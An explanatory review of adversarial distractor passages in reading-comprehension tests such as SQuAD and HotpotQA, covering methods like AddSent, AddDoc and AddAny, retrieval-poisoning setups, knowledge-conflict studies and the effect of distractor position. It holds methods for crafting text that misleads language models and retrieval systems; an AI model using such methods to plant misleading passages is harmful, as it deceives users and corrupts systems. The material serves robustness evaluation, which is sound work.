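# Adversarial distractor documents in reading-comprehension tests: construction, position, number and what the scores show

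## How reading comprehension is tested with misleading passages

In a reading-comprehension test for machines, a program gets a text and a question about it, and earns marks when its answer agrees with a reference answer written by people. Researchers treat the score as a measure of how well the program understands language. One way to check that interpretation is to add *distractors* to the text, which are passages that look as if they answer the question but do not. If careful human readers still give the original answer and the program does not, the program was probably reaching some of its answers in a way the test's makers did not intend.

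*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) illustrates this with a question that asks what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics (IFFHS) voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A document about Kasper names his father as the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel, and another reports that the IFFHS voted Peter the World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992. A reader can combine the two to get the answer. But a program can get the same answer without the document about Kasper, by finding the one place where "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" appear together and copying the honour next to them. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which method the program used.

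Jiang and Bansal then added one more document, a copy of Peter's page with another name in place of his and "Defender" in place of "Goalkeeper". The right answer stays the same, because the man on the new page is not Kasper's father, but the keywords now lead to two honours. The neural network under test, a 2018 design, had answered correctly before the document was added, but now answered "IFFHS World's Best Defender".

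### SQuAD and its two scores

The classic tests in this literature are *extractive*, meaning that the program answers a question by marking a stretch of the text, called a *span*, instead of writing its own answer. They are modelled on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to read single paragraphs of Wikipedia, write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, in a paragraph on the weather, precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". The program is given only that paragraph, so it never has to choose between documents.

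Spans make marking easy, since a script can compare two short strings. Rajpurkar and colleagues use two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after that normalisation. *F1* gives credit for partial overlap. It treats each answer as a bag of words and combines precision P (the share of the program's words that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the program's answer):

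$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The final F1 is the average over all questions. Here are both scores for three answers, the last of them built on a pair of phrases that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention:

| Program's answer | Reference answer | EM | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's Best Goalkeeper | World's Best Goalkeeper | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
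| IFFHS World's Best Defender | World's Best Goalkeeper | 0 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| movement of the monsoon trough | monsoon trough | 0 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |

The wrong honour scores 0.57 on F1, only 0.10 less than a reasonable answer that is longer than necessary. Both score zero on EM. People also lose marks over wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowd worker's answers against those of the others, they got 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, and they attributed most of the mismatches to optional words.

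F1's partial credit for shared words is the bigger problem in distractor tests, because a good fake answer is often nearly identical to the true one. A program that gave the fake answer to every question with a distractor like the Schmeichel one would still have an F1 of 57%. Jiang and Bansal report EM for this reason, though they found the same trends under F1.

### HotpotQA and its ten paragraphs

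In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) objected that most SQuAD questions can be answered by matching the question to a single sentence. They wanted questions that require a reader to combine documents, so they showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needs both. The resulting dataset, HotpotQA, has 112,779 questions. The two paragraphs behind each question are its *supporting documents*, and a question intended to require facts from two or more documents is a *multi-hop question*.

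In most of the pairs, the opening paragraph of one article links to the other. The subject of the linked article is usually the *bridge entity*, the person or thing that leads from one supporting document to the next. Yang and colleagues' example asks for the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead. A reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then look up his birthday. In the football question, the bridge entity is Peter Schmeichel. *AT²PO* (2026) contains a record of a language model with a search engine taking this route, by first identifying Kasper's father and then searching for Peter Schmeichel, the IFFHS and 1992. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These name both subjects, so there is no bridge entity to find.

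Datasets differ in what they count as a hop. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) offer a general definition, which requires that some set of two or more available documents together entail the answer. They mean this to exclude questions that a single hop can solve, but the wording does not quite do so. A question that one document can answer still meets the definition, because that document plus any other is a set of two that entails the answer.

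In the test's *distractor setting*, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which are the supporting documents. Yang and colleagues retrieved the other eight from Wikipedia, using the question as the search query and ranking paragraphs by bigram tf-idf, which measures overlap in words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. They then shuffled all ten paragraphs.

Misleading passages now reach language models through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a retriever fetches documents for each question from a large collection and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses HotpotQA as one of three question sets for testing such systems, and its examples include the Schmeichel question.

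### Why the original distractors were often too weak

Yang and colleagues' 2018 baseline scored 48.4% exact match (EM) with the supporting documents alone and 44.4% with all ten paragraphs, so adding the eight distractors lowered its score by only four points.

The crowd workers wrote their questions without seeing the eight extra paragraphs, and nobody made sure that those paragraphs contained a rival answer. Word overlap finds pages on the right topic, but those pages can still contain nothing that a hasty reader could mistake for the answer. When Jiao and colleagues ran the Schmeichel question through their own retriever, the irrelevant pages it returned described the IFFHS award for goalkeepers, the IFFHS award for club coaches (which began only in 1996) and a diploma for handball referees. None of them mentions another person whom the IFFHS voted the best at something in 1992. If anything,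 the page on the goalkeeping award would help a keyword-matcher find the right answer.

Jiang and Bansal use the term *reasoning shortcut* for this way of skipping the first hop, in which the program finds the answer by matching words, without the intended chain of reasoning. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) defines a shortcut more broadly, as any statistical correlation in the data that lets a model do well without acquiring all the knowledge the task was supposed to require. Jiang and Bansal found the narrower kind in 26 (52%) of 50 bridge questions drawn at random from HotpotQA's development set, the part of the data that researchers use to check models before the final test. Because the sample is small, a 95% interval around that figure runs from a little under 40% to about 65%. Even the low end is high for a dataset meant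 to make shortcuts useless. The count excludes comparison questions, which make up about a fifth of the development set and in which Jiang and Bansal thought shortcuts were rare.

Yang and colleagues had looked for a similar weakness and found much less of it. In their sample of 100 questions, about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. The figures are compatible because the two teams counted different things. Yang and colleagues asked whether one paragraph is enough to establish the answer. Peter Schmeichel's page alone does not establish that he is Kasper's father, so that question counts as multi-hop. Jiang and Bansal asked whether a program could find the answer anyway, given the rest of the context. One of Yang and colleagues' own examples of multi-hop reasoning shows the difference. The question is which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates had the nickname "The Cobra". Only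 one of the paragraphs mentions the Pirates, so strictly a reader needs both. But anyone who searches for "The Cobra" finds Dave Parker at once, and will be right unless the context includes someone else with that nickname.

Whether a shortcut of this kind works therefore depends on the other documents supplied with the question, and a well-chosen distractor can block it. Adding distractors cannot, however, fix a question that one document fully answers. Jiang and Bansal give the example of asking who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. One document identifies *The Babadook* as Kent's debut and names its producers in the same sentence, so no added document could make the question require two documents without contradicting that one.

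The wording of the question also affects how well keyword matching works. Specific terms such as "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" make it much easier. Jiang and Bansal contrast this with a question about what government position the actress who played a certain character held. "Government position" is vague enough that an ordinary distractor may well mention another person's post, and keyword matching then fails without a specially written passage.

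### Adversarial accuracy

The idea of adding the missing rival on purpose is older than HotpotQA. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried it on SQuAD and gave the test its standard form. Let f be the model, and let each example consist of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. Let v be the F1 score of the model's answer on one example. Ordinary accuracy is the average of v over the test set D:

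$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),\,f\big)$$

An *adversary* A is any procedure that takes an example and returns an altered one. It may consult the model while doing so. *Adversarial accuracy* is the same average over the altered examples:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

The formulas differ only in the A inside the sum. A model's adversarial accuracy is always relative to a particular way of altering the examples, so a weak adversary will make a model with poor comprehension look robust.

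One of Jia and Liang's examples concerns the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway. They added a sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a 2016 system, BiDAF Ensemble, changed its answer from Elway to Dean. (The two names have no word in common, so F1 does no harm here.)

Jia and Liang set two requirements for altered examples so that the resulting score is meaningful. An altered example must be valid, meaning that a human would still judge the stated answer correct. It must also be "close" to the original, a term they do not define precisely. Closeness keeps the comparison fair, because if an adversary swapped in a longer and harder text on another subject, a lower score would show only that the new test was harder. Jiang and Bansal adopt both requirements for HotpotQA and add a third,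 that no shortcut in the altered context should lead to a single answer.

Validity is the more important of Jia and Liang's two requirements, and it is easy to violate. A *valid distractor* leaves the original answer correct for a careful reader. Jiao and colleagues study attackers who plant false passages in a document collection. In their version of the Schmeichel question, five planted passages describe Peter Schmeichel as the World's Best Defender of 1992, while one genuine document describes him as the World's Best Goalkeeper. Even a careful reader can't resolve this conflict without knowing which source to trust, so a model that follows the five planted passages has been given false information, and its error doesn't show that it was matching keywords. Jiang and Bansal's altered page is a valid distractor because it gives the same false honour to a different man, so it and the genuine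 page could both be true.

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, but Jia and Liang stress that their test looks for the opposite fault. In the image experiments, researchers add noise too faint for a person to see, and the classifier gives the picture a different label. Jia and Liang call this *oversensitivity*, because the model reacts to a change that makes no difference. They test reading systems for *overstability*, a failure to react to a change that does make a difference. They compare a sentence in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 with one in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences differ by only two words but state different facts, and an overstable system treats both as answers to a question about Tesla.

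The closest equivalent of the image test would be to paraphrase the text and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Liang decided against this because most edits to a sentence alter its meaning, which makes reliable paraphrases hard to generate by machine. Their method, AddSent, instead adds a sentence with a deliberately altered meaning to the SQuAD paragraph and leaves the existing text unchanged. Similarly, Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc adds altered copies of a whole supporting document to HotpotQA examples.

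## Writing a misleading passage that leaves the correct answer correct

The easiest way to make a distractor tempting is to make it answer the question, but that makes it invalid. AddSent and AddDoc avoid this by replacing names or other key words the question depends on. AddSent starts from the question and AddDoc from a supporting document.

### AddSent

Jia and Liang illustrate their four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

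1. *Alter the question.* A script replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with a near neighbour in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. *Invent an answer of the same type.* Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one stock answer for each by hand. For a person it is always Jeff Dean, which is how that name got into the Super Bowl paragraph. For the ABC question it is "Central Park".
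3. *Turn both into a statement.* About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. *Have people correct and filter it.* Five crowd workers each edit the sentence. Three others then discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

Finally, Jia and Liang run the model on every surviving version and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

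The first step makes the sentence valid, because what NBC does abroad has no bearing on which part of ABC distributes programmes at home. The sentence doesn't have to be true or even sensible. Another in the same data reads "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

Each alteration also makes the sentence less like the question, and a short question has few words to spare. Among the examples on which the BiDAF Ensemble model kept its right answer, 32.7% had questions of eight words or fewer. Among those on which it switched to a wrong one, only 11.8% did. Sometimes the result hardly works as a distractor at all. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which mentions no method that anyone could mistake for the answer. (The model answered "corruption" anyway.)

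If the script finds nothing to change, or if crowd workers reject every version, the example goes into the test unchanged. These unchanged examples raise the adversarial score, so the score understates how often the added sentences mislead a model when they are present.

### Variants that need more or less access to the model

Choosing the most damaging of several sentences requires some access to the model under test. Jia and Liang built three variants that need different amounts of access. They ran the original method and all three variants on two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, both designs from 2016. Without added text, these four systems averaged 75.7 F1.

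| Method | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging of the approved sentences | Its answer to each candidate | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common English words, chosen by search | Its probabilities for all answers, over many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words chosen by search, question words allowed | Its probabilities for all answers, over many queries | 6.7 |

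AddAny starts with ten random common words and replaces them one position at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the one that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. It needs the model's answer probabilities because most one-word changes don't change the final answer, so that answer alone usually gives no basis for choosing between words.

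AddAny produces by far the lowest score in the table, but much of its effect is specific to the model its word strings were built against. Strings built against BiDAF Ensemble cut that system to 2.7 F1 but left the single Match-LSTM model at 48.8. The strings are also gibberish. AddOneSent is the fairest of the four for comparing systems, since each system reads the same sentence. Scores are 12 points lower on AddSent because it picks the sentence that works best against each model.

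### AddDoc

To block the shortcut that skips the first hop, Jiang and Bansal needed a passage that matches the last part of the question but not the first. They started with the supporting document that contains the answer.

In the worked example, the question asks for the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. Warrier's page names Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), and the TCS page gives the city as Mumbai. None of the eight original distractors mentions a headquarters, so a program can find "Mumbai" by looking only for the word "headquarters".

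AddDoc copies the TCS page and first changes the answer, "Mumbai". It searches the ten nearest GloVe neighbours of "Mumbai" for one that shares no more than three consecutive letters with it, and finds "Delhi". If no neighbour qualifies, it uses the answer to another HotpotQA question. In a longer answer, it changes one content word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".

At this point the copy is still about TCS, which makes it invalid. Warrier worked for TCS, and the copy now places TCS in Delhi, so "Delhi" has the same support as "Mumbai". AddDoc therefore also replaces the copy's title, and every mention of it in the text, with a title drawn at random from the dataset, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit".

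| Version of the TCS page | Chain it supports | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Warrier → TCS → Mumbai | Mumbai |
| Copy with a new city | Warrier → TCS → Delhi | Delhi, in conflict with the original |
| Copy with a new city and a new title | Valencia Street Circuit → Delhi, with no link to Warrier | None, so Mumbai stands |

Replacing the title with a random one removes the bridge entity from the copy. If the copy also mentions the title of the other supporting document, AddDoc replaces that too. If both supporting documents contain the answer, AddDoc applies the procedure to each in turn. The resulting page describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited as an Indian technology company with headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". With this page in the context, the model changed its answer from Mumbai to Delhi.

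The new page is nonsense, since the Valencia Street Circuit is a racing track in Spain and Delhi is not in Maharashtra. It is still a valid distractor because nothing in it concerns TCS. But a model with enough general knowledge could also answer correctly by rejecting the page as implausible, without connecting Warrier to his employer. A right answer under AddDoc is therefore weaker evidence that a model used multi-hop reasoning than a wrong answer is that it took a shortcut.

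The random title could also reveal which document was altered. A genuine title such as "Tata Consultancy Services" often appears in a second document, whereas "Valencia Street Circuit" would appear only in the altered copy. A model trained on such examples could learn to ignore any document whose title occurs only once, and would then score well without reasoning any better. To prevent this, for each altered copy Jiang and Bansal replace an original distractor with a real document from elsewhere in the development set that contains the same title.

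This precaution turned out to be unnecessary for the models of 2019. Jiang and Bansal also trained models on altered examples without the extra documents. Those models did just as well when the extra documents were present, so they had apparently not learned the trick. Jiang and Bansal kept the step in case later models did.

AddDoc needs no access to the model, but using it requires knowing which documents are supporting documents, and it assumes that one of their titles is the bridge entity. It also leaves comparison questions unaltered, which limits how far the overall score can fall.

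### Altering the relation and keeping the names

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Augmentation Training*, argue against changing the names in a multi-hop question, because names connect the documents and a sentence without them looks irrelevant. Their method splits the question into its hops and changes the words for a relation in one of them. For example, one question asks when the singer of the song "Orange" was born, and the answer is 1975. The distractor says that the producer of "Orange" was born in 1950.

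Ding and colleagues compared their method with AddDoc and AddSent on DFGN, a 2019 system that reasons over a graph of the names in the text, using only HotpotQA's bridge questions. DFGN scored 38.9% EM under AddDoc, 20.1% under AddSent and 17.7% under their method. Their method inserts a sentence into every paragraph of the context, whereas AddDoc adds separate documents, so the methods differ in the amount and placement of the misleading text as well as its wording. The scores therefore don't establish that altered relations mislead better than altered names.

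A second experiment in the same work keeps the method fixed and varies only which words change. When Ding and colleagues altered the names instead of the relations, three systems from 2018 to 2020 scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher, so altering relations misled them slightly more. The amount of the question altered made a bigger difference. On questions with a bridge entity to find, changing both hops instead of only the first raised the three systems' scores by 5 to 12 points. A distractor that keeps half of the question intact is much more misleading than one that changes all of it.

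Keeping the names creates a risk to validity that AddDoc avoids. For example, if the singer of "Orange" had also produced it, 1950 and 1975 would contradict each other.

### Choosing real passages

A test-maker can search for a real passage that misleads instead of writing a false one. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used a model to find such passages. They adapted BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to read each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately, estimate how likely each is to contain no answer, and answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model cannot combine two paragraphs, but it still scored 67.08 F1, close to the best systems of the time.

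Min and colleagues then looked for the reason in 100 bridge questions and attributed 35% of them to weak distractors. One of these asks about an actress's government position, and Jiang and Bansal had offered it as an example of good wording. Its vague wording prevents keyword matching, but Min and colleagues point out that only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can find the answer by matching its type, without finding out which character she played.

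To find stronger distractors, they retrieved 50 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia for each question using tf-idf, as HotpotQA's makers had. They ran their single-paragraph model on all 50 and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than a tenth of these were among the original distractors. In a stricter version, they first removed candidates of the wrong type, so that a question about a person got paragraphs about people.

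| Distractors in the test | F1 after regular training | F1 after training on selected distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Selected by the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Selected, matching type only | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The selected paragraphs lowered the model's score by about 20 points, but retraining on paragraphs selected in the same way recovered about two thirds of the loss. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it had not learned to connect documents. Most of the selected paragraphs must therefore have misled it through habits that retraining could remove, and few can have required a second hop. Min and colleagues concluded in 2019 that finding a small set of distractors that does require one was still an open problem. AddDoc has an advantage here because it builds a rival for each question instead of relying on Wikipedia to contain one.

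Real passages pose the opposite threat to validity. The text is accurate, but a passage used as a distractor may contain the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, call such passages false negatives. They discard any passage that contains the answer outright. They also use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and discard any passage that implies the reference answer is the answer to the question. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, retrieve Wikipedia passages with BM25, which ranks texts by shared words, and have GPT-4o mini remove any that give the answer, even in paraphrase. They also bring all passages to between 100 and 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length does not distinguish one kind of passage from another.

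Amiraz and colleagues also changed the search itself. Their retriever turns each question and passage into a vector and returns the passages nearest to the question. From the vector of the question q they subtract the vector of the answer a:

$$E'(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda\,E_D(a)$$

The functions E_Q and E_D turn questions and passages into vectors. The search ranks passages higher when they are close to the topic and far from the answer, and λ sets how much distance from the answer counts. A λ of 1 worked best in the tests.

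For some questions no suitable passage exists, for example when only one document in a small collection covers the topic. Amiraz and colleagues therefore also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, write four kinds of distractor:

| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives a fact close to the one asked for | The birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son, for a question about Lincoln's own |
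| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would differ | What Roman couples did on a fifth anniversary, for a question about the traditional gift |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | That students pay no tax on earnings, described as a misconception |
| Modal statement | Offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility | A way in which the pyramids "may have been built" |

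The first three keep the right answer correct if the writer words them properly. A modal statement is a more borderline case. A reader who also has a document that settles the question will prefer that document to a statement with "may" in it, but can't say that the hedged statement is false.

In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a distractor from each test question, and a filter removes any that would help solve the problem. The filter removed 2.7% of the dataset. Such filters may miss a distractor that states a different answer about the same subject, because it neither contains nor implies the right answer. This matters little for retrieved text, because encyclopedia articles seldom contradict each other in this way. But a language model told to mislead can easily produce such a contradiction, so written distractors need a separate check for it.

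### Checking the passages by hand

Jia and Liang read 100 AddSent examples that had made BiDAF Ensemble change a right answer to a wrong one, and found one contradiction. The script had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the new sentence still answered the question but gave a different answer. Choosing replacements by word vectors can cause this mistake, because a word's neighbours include near-synonyms as well as words with different meanings, and only the latter make valid distractors. Jia and Liang also found seven minor grammatical errors, none of which made a sentence hard to understand. They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny examples.

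Jiang and Bansal found no contradiction in 50 random examples from their test with four altered copies. They say one could arise if some entity other than the titles links the two supporting documents, because changing the titles leaves that link in place and the altered copy then supports its false answer. Ding and colleagues judged 100 of their own examples and report that all read naturally and none would mislead a person.

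These samples are small, so finding no contradictions in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or slightly more if the 50 included comparison questions, which AddDoc does not alter. This hardly affects the main result, because Jiang and Bansal's simplest model lost almost 16 points of EM on the test with four copies, and contradictions at that rate could explain less than half of the loss. But they could account for a difference of two or three points between two models if one followed the contradicting page more often.

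### When the passage contradicts the evidence

Some researchers deliberately change the correct answer, which would make an AddDoc test invalid. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes a procedure that replaces every mention of the answer in a passage with another name and then counts the new name as correct. If the TCS page were the passage and "Delhi" replaced "Mumbai" throughout, "Delhi" would be marked correct and "Mumbai" wrong. This tests whether a model answers from the passage or from what it learned in training.

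With several passages, a researcher can alter some and leave the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports how often a model then gave each answer, here for questions from a set called NQ Open:

| Share of passages altered | EM with the original answer | EM with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.35 | 9.51 |
| 50% | 45.50 | 27.51 |
| 75% | 21.85 | 48.84 |
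| 100% | 0.00 | 68.12 |

The model's answers shifted with the balance of original and conflicting passages. At an even split, it still gave the original answer more often, possibly because it had memorized some of the answers in training. Both columns show which source the model follows, not how well it comprehends the text, since careful reading alone cannot settle such a conflict.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that studies of conflicts between a document and a model's training reached opposite conclusions because they tested different situations. A model that sees a single document tends to follow it, even when it contradicts the model's training. The same model tends not to follow the document if the model has already committed to an answer or has first seen evidence for that answer. In a third kind of study, the task specifies which source the model should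 use.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, object to swapped names for another reason. A swap leaves the surrounding text as it was, so the contradiction is shallow and bears little resemblance to real disagreements between sources. In one part of their dataset they took scientific claims with genuine evidence and had GPT-5 write counter-evidence in the same style, with citations that look like those of real experiments. The model has to reach the verdict that the genuine evidence supports. GPT-5 did so in 61.5% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. These three models date from 2025, and their scores are low, but they are not comparable with scores under AddDoc. To get full marks here, a model must recognise which of two well-written accounts is fabricated, which takes subject knowledge or a good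 nose for sources. Under AddDoc it only has to notice that a page is about somebody else. (Yang, Liu and colleagues also found that models lean towards whichever evidence comes first, so the order of the passages can influence the result.)

Few studies put valid and contradicting passages side by side. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, did so while developing a filter for retrieval systems, and made three kinds of passage from a sentence that states the right answer:

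- A *conflicting* passage puts a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. If the sentence says that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world, the passage says it of Taipei 101.
- A *negated* passage keeps the right answer and denies it, for example by stating that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest.
- An *adversarial* passage moves both the answer and its setting to a different subject, so that it contradicts nothing. A sentence about the home town of Iowa State's football coach becomes one about the home town of a player at Minnesota State.

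Only the adversarial kind is a valid distractor. Won and colleagues started from contexts that contained the answer, changed one document, and measured the accuracy of a plain language model without their filter. (Their default model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from 2024.)

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy before the change | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
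| NQ-wiki | 327 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.0% | 54.7% |
| WebQ | 264 | 24.2% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 46.2% |
| MedQA | 57 | 35.1% | 22.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| NQ-google | 30 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 48.0% |

Conflicting passages hurt performance more than adversarial ones on four of the five sets, but most of the differences were small: two questions on RealtimeQA, one on MedQA and five on WebQ. On NQ-google, adversarial passages hurt performance more, by two questions. Only the 18-question difference on NQ-wiki gives the pattern much support.

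Even there, contradiction may not be the reason. Won and colleagues also mixed their passages into search results and used a ranking model to sort them all by relevance to the question. On a scale from 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom, the conflicting passages for NQ-wiki averaged 0.29. The adversarial ones, which are the valid distractors, averaged 0.71, so they were less relevant to the question. One example in the instructions for writing them turns a sentence about the United States ending trade with Cuba in 1961 into one about South Korea starting to import from Africa in 1987, which few readers would confuse with the original. AddDoc, by contrast, keeps nearly all of the original page. A fair comparison would need valid and contradicting passages that resemble the question equally closely.

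The negated passages raised accuracy on all five sets, by 14 to 24 points. Won and colleagues suggest that the model relies on shared words and on what it remembers, and so gives the right answer even when a passage denies it. If so, scoring only the answer counts a misreading as a success. Ding and colleagues had foreseen a version of this problem and gave every distractor a fake answer, partly because if a distractor contained the real one, nobody could tell whether a correct response came from the evidence or from the distractor.

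In their main evaluation, Won and colleagues want a system to decline to answer whenever the context includes any of the three kinds of passage. That is reasonable for a conflicting passage, but it reverses the usual standard for an adversarial one. Suppose a system recognizes that the sentence about Minnesota State concerns someone else and correctly names the home town of Iowa State's coach. It would pass a distractor test like Jia and Liang's, but Won and colleagues would mark it wrong.

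## Where the distractor goes: appending, prepending and random insertion

AddSent always puts its sentence at the end of the paragraph. Jia and Liang call this choice "somewhat arbitrary", but they avoid the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to state the topic, and a distractor there would look odd. They avoid the middle because a distractor there can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which may make the distractor invalid. For example, the Super Bowl paragraph opens with a sentence about Peyton Manning and continues "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". If the sentence about Jeff Dean came between the two, "He" would refer to Dean. John Elway would still be the quarterback who was 38, but a question about the oldest quarterback would have a different answer.

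AddDoc mostly avoids this problem because it adds whole documents, and pronouns rarely refer from one document to another. Jiang and Bansal therefore tried prepending their altered copies and inserting them at random positions.

A distractor's position can affect the score because a model may rely more on some parts of a text than on others. A model trained on texts with distractors may also learn where the distractors usually appear, and this had a much larger effect in the experiments of 2017 to 2019.

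### Training on distractors that always come last

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, one of the published systems they had tested, on the original SQuAD examples plus a version of each with an AddSent sentence at the end. They skipped the correction by crowd workers because it would have cost too much for a whole training set. BiDAF's F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the retrained model's 75.1 without distractors.

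They then built a variant of the test called AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, with Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean as the stock person. The retrained model scored only 39.2 on it, against 34.3 for the model without the extra training. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. But AddSentMod changes both the position and the fake answers, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the 31-point gap comes from position.

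Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes. They used BSAE, an extension of BiDAF that ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. They trained it on plain SQuAD, on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples had an AddSent distractor at the end, and on a similar mixture called AddSentDiverse, with distractors in random places and more varied fake answers. The F1 scores were:

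| Training data | No distractor | Appended (AddSent) | Prepended | Random | Prepended, new fake answers (AddSentMod) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 | 50.20 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 | 64.23 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 | 78.19 |

The regularly trained model lost about half its score wherever the distractor went. Its scores for the three positions were within two points of each other, and random insertion gave the lowest. If broken pronouns made some of the random-insertion examples invalid, they can't have lowered the model's score much.

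The model trained on appended distractors lost 27.6 points when the distractor moved to the front, and another 5.1 when the fake answers changed too. Position therefore accounts for roughly five sixths of the 32.7-point gap. Jia and Liang found a gap of about the same size with BiDAF, so position was probably the main cause there as well.

The same model scored 59.03 under random insertion, roughly what one would expect if it had learned to handle a distractor only in last place. If it scores 79.55 when the distractor lands last and 51.96 otherwise, a score of 59.03 implies that about a quarter of the distractors landed last, which is plausible for paragraphs of three to seven sentences. When the model answered wrongly under random insertion, its answer overlapped the distractor 77% of the time.

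The model had probably learned to avoid answering from a last sentence that resembled the question when there was another candidate elsewhere. It can't have ignored the last sentence altogether. Four fifths of its training examples were plain SQuAD, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer. A model that never answered from the last sentence would lose all of those questions, but this one lost less than a point on the test without distractors.

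### Predicting the habit from the placement

Wang and Bansal also trained BSAE on sets that differed only in where the distractors went. They tested each version with appended and with prepended distractors:

| Place in training | F1, appended in the test | F1, prepended in the test |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence (InsFirst) | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence (InsFront-3) | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle (InsMid) | 74.74 | 74.33 |
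| Sixth sentence (InsFront-6) | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Last sentence (InsLast) | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random (InsRandom) | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Placing the distractor always at the start or always at the end gives the best score on the test with the same placement and the worst on the other. Random placement does not score best on either test, but it has the highest average, 76.85.

To explain this pattern, Wang and Bansal estimate how strongly a model will suspect each sentence on position alone. Let n be the number of sentences in a paragraph, including the distractor. Let X be the distractor's place counted from the front, and let Y be the number of sentences after it. A model that reads in both directions can learn how X and Y are distributed over the training set. Its suspicion of sentence a is then

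$$S(a) = P(X=a) + P(Y=n-a)$$

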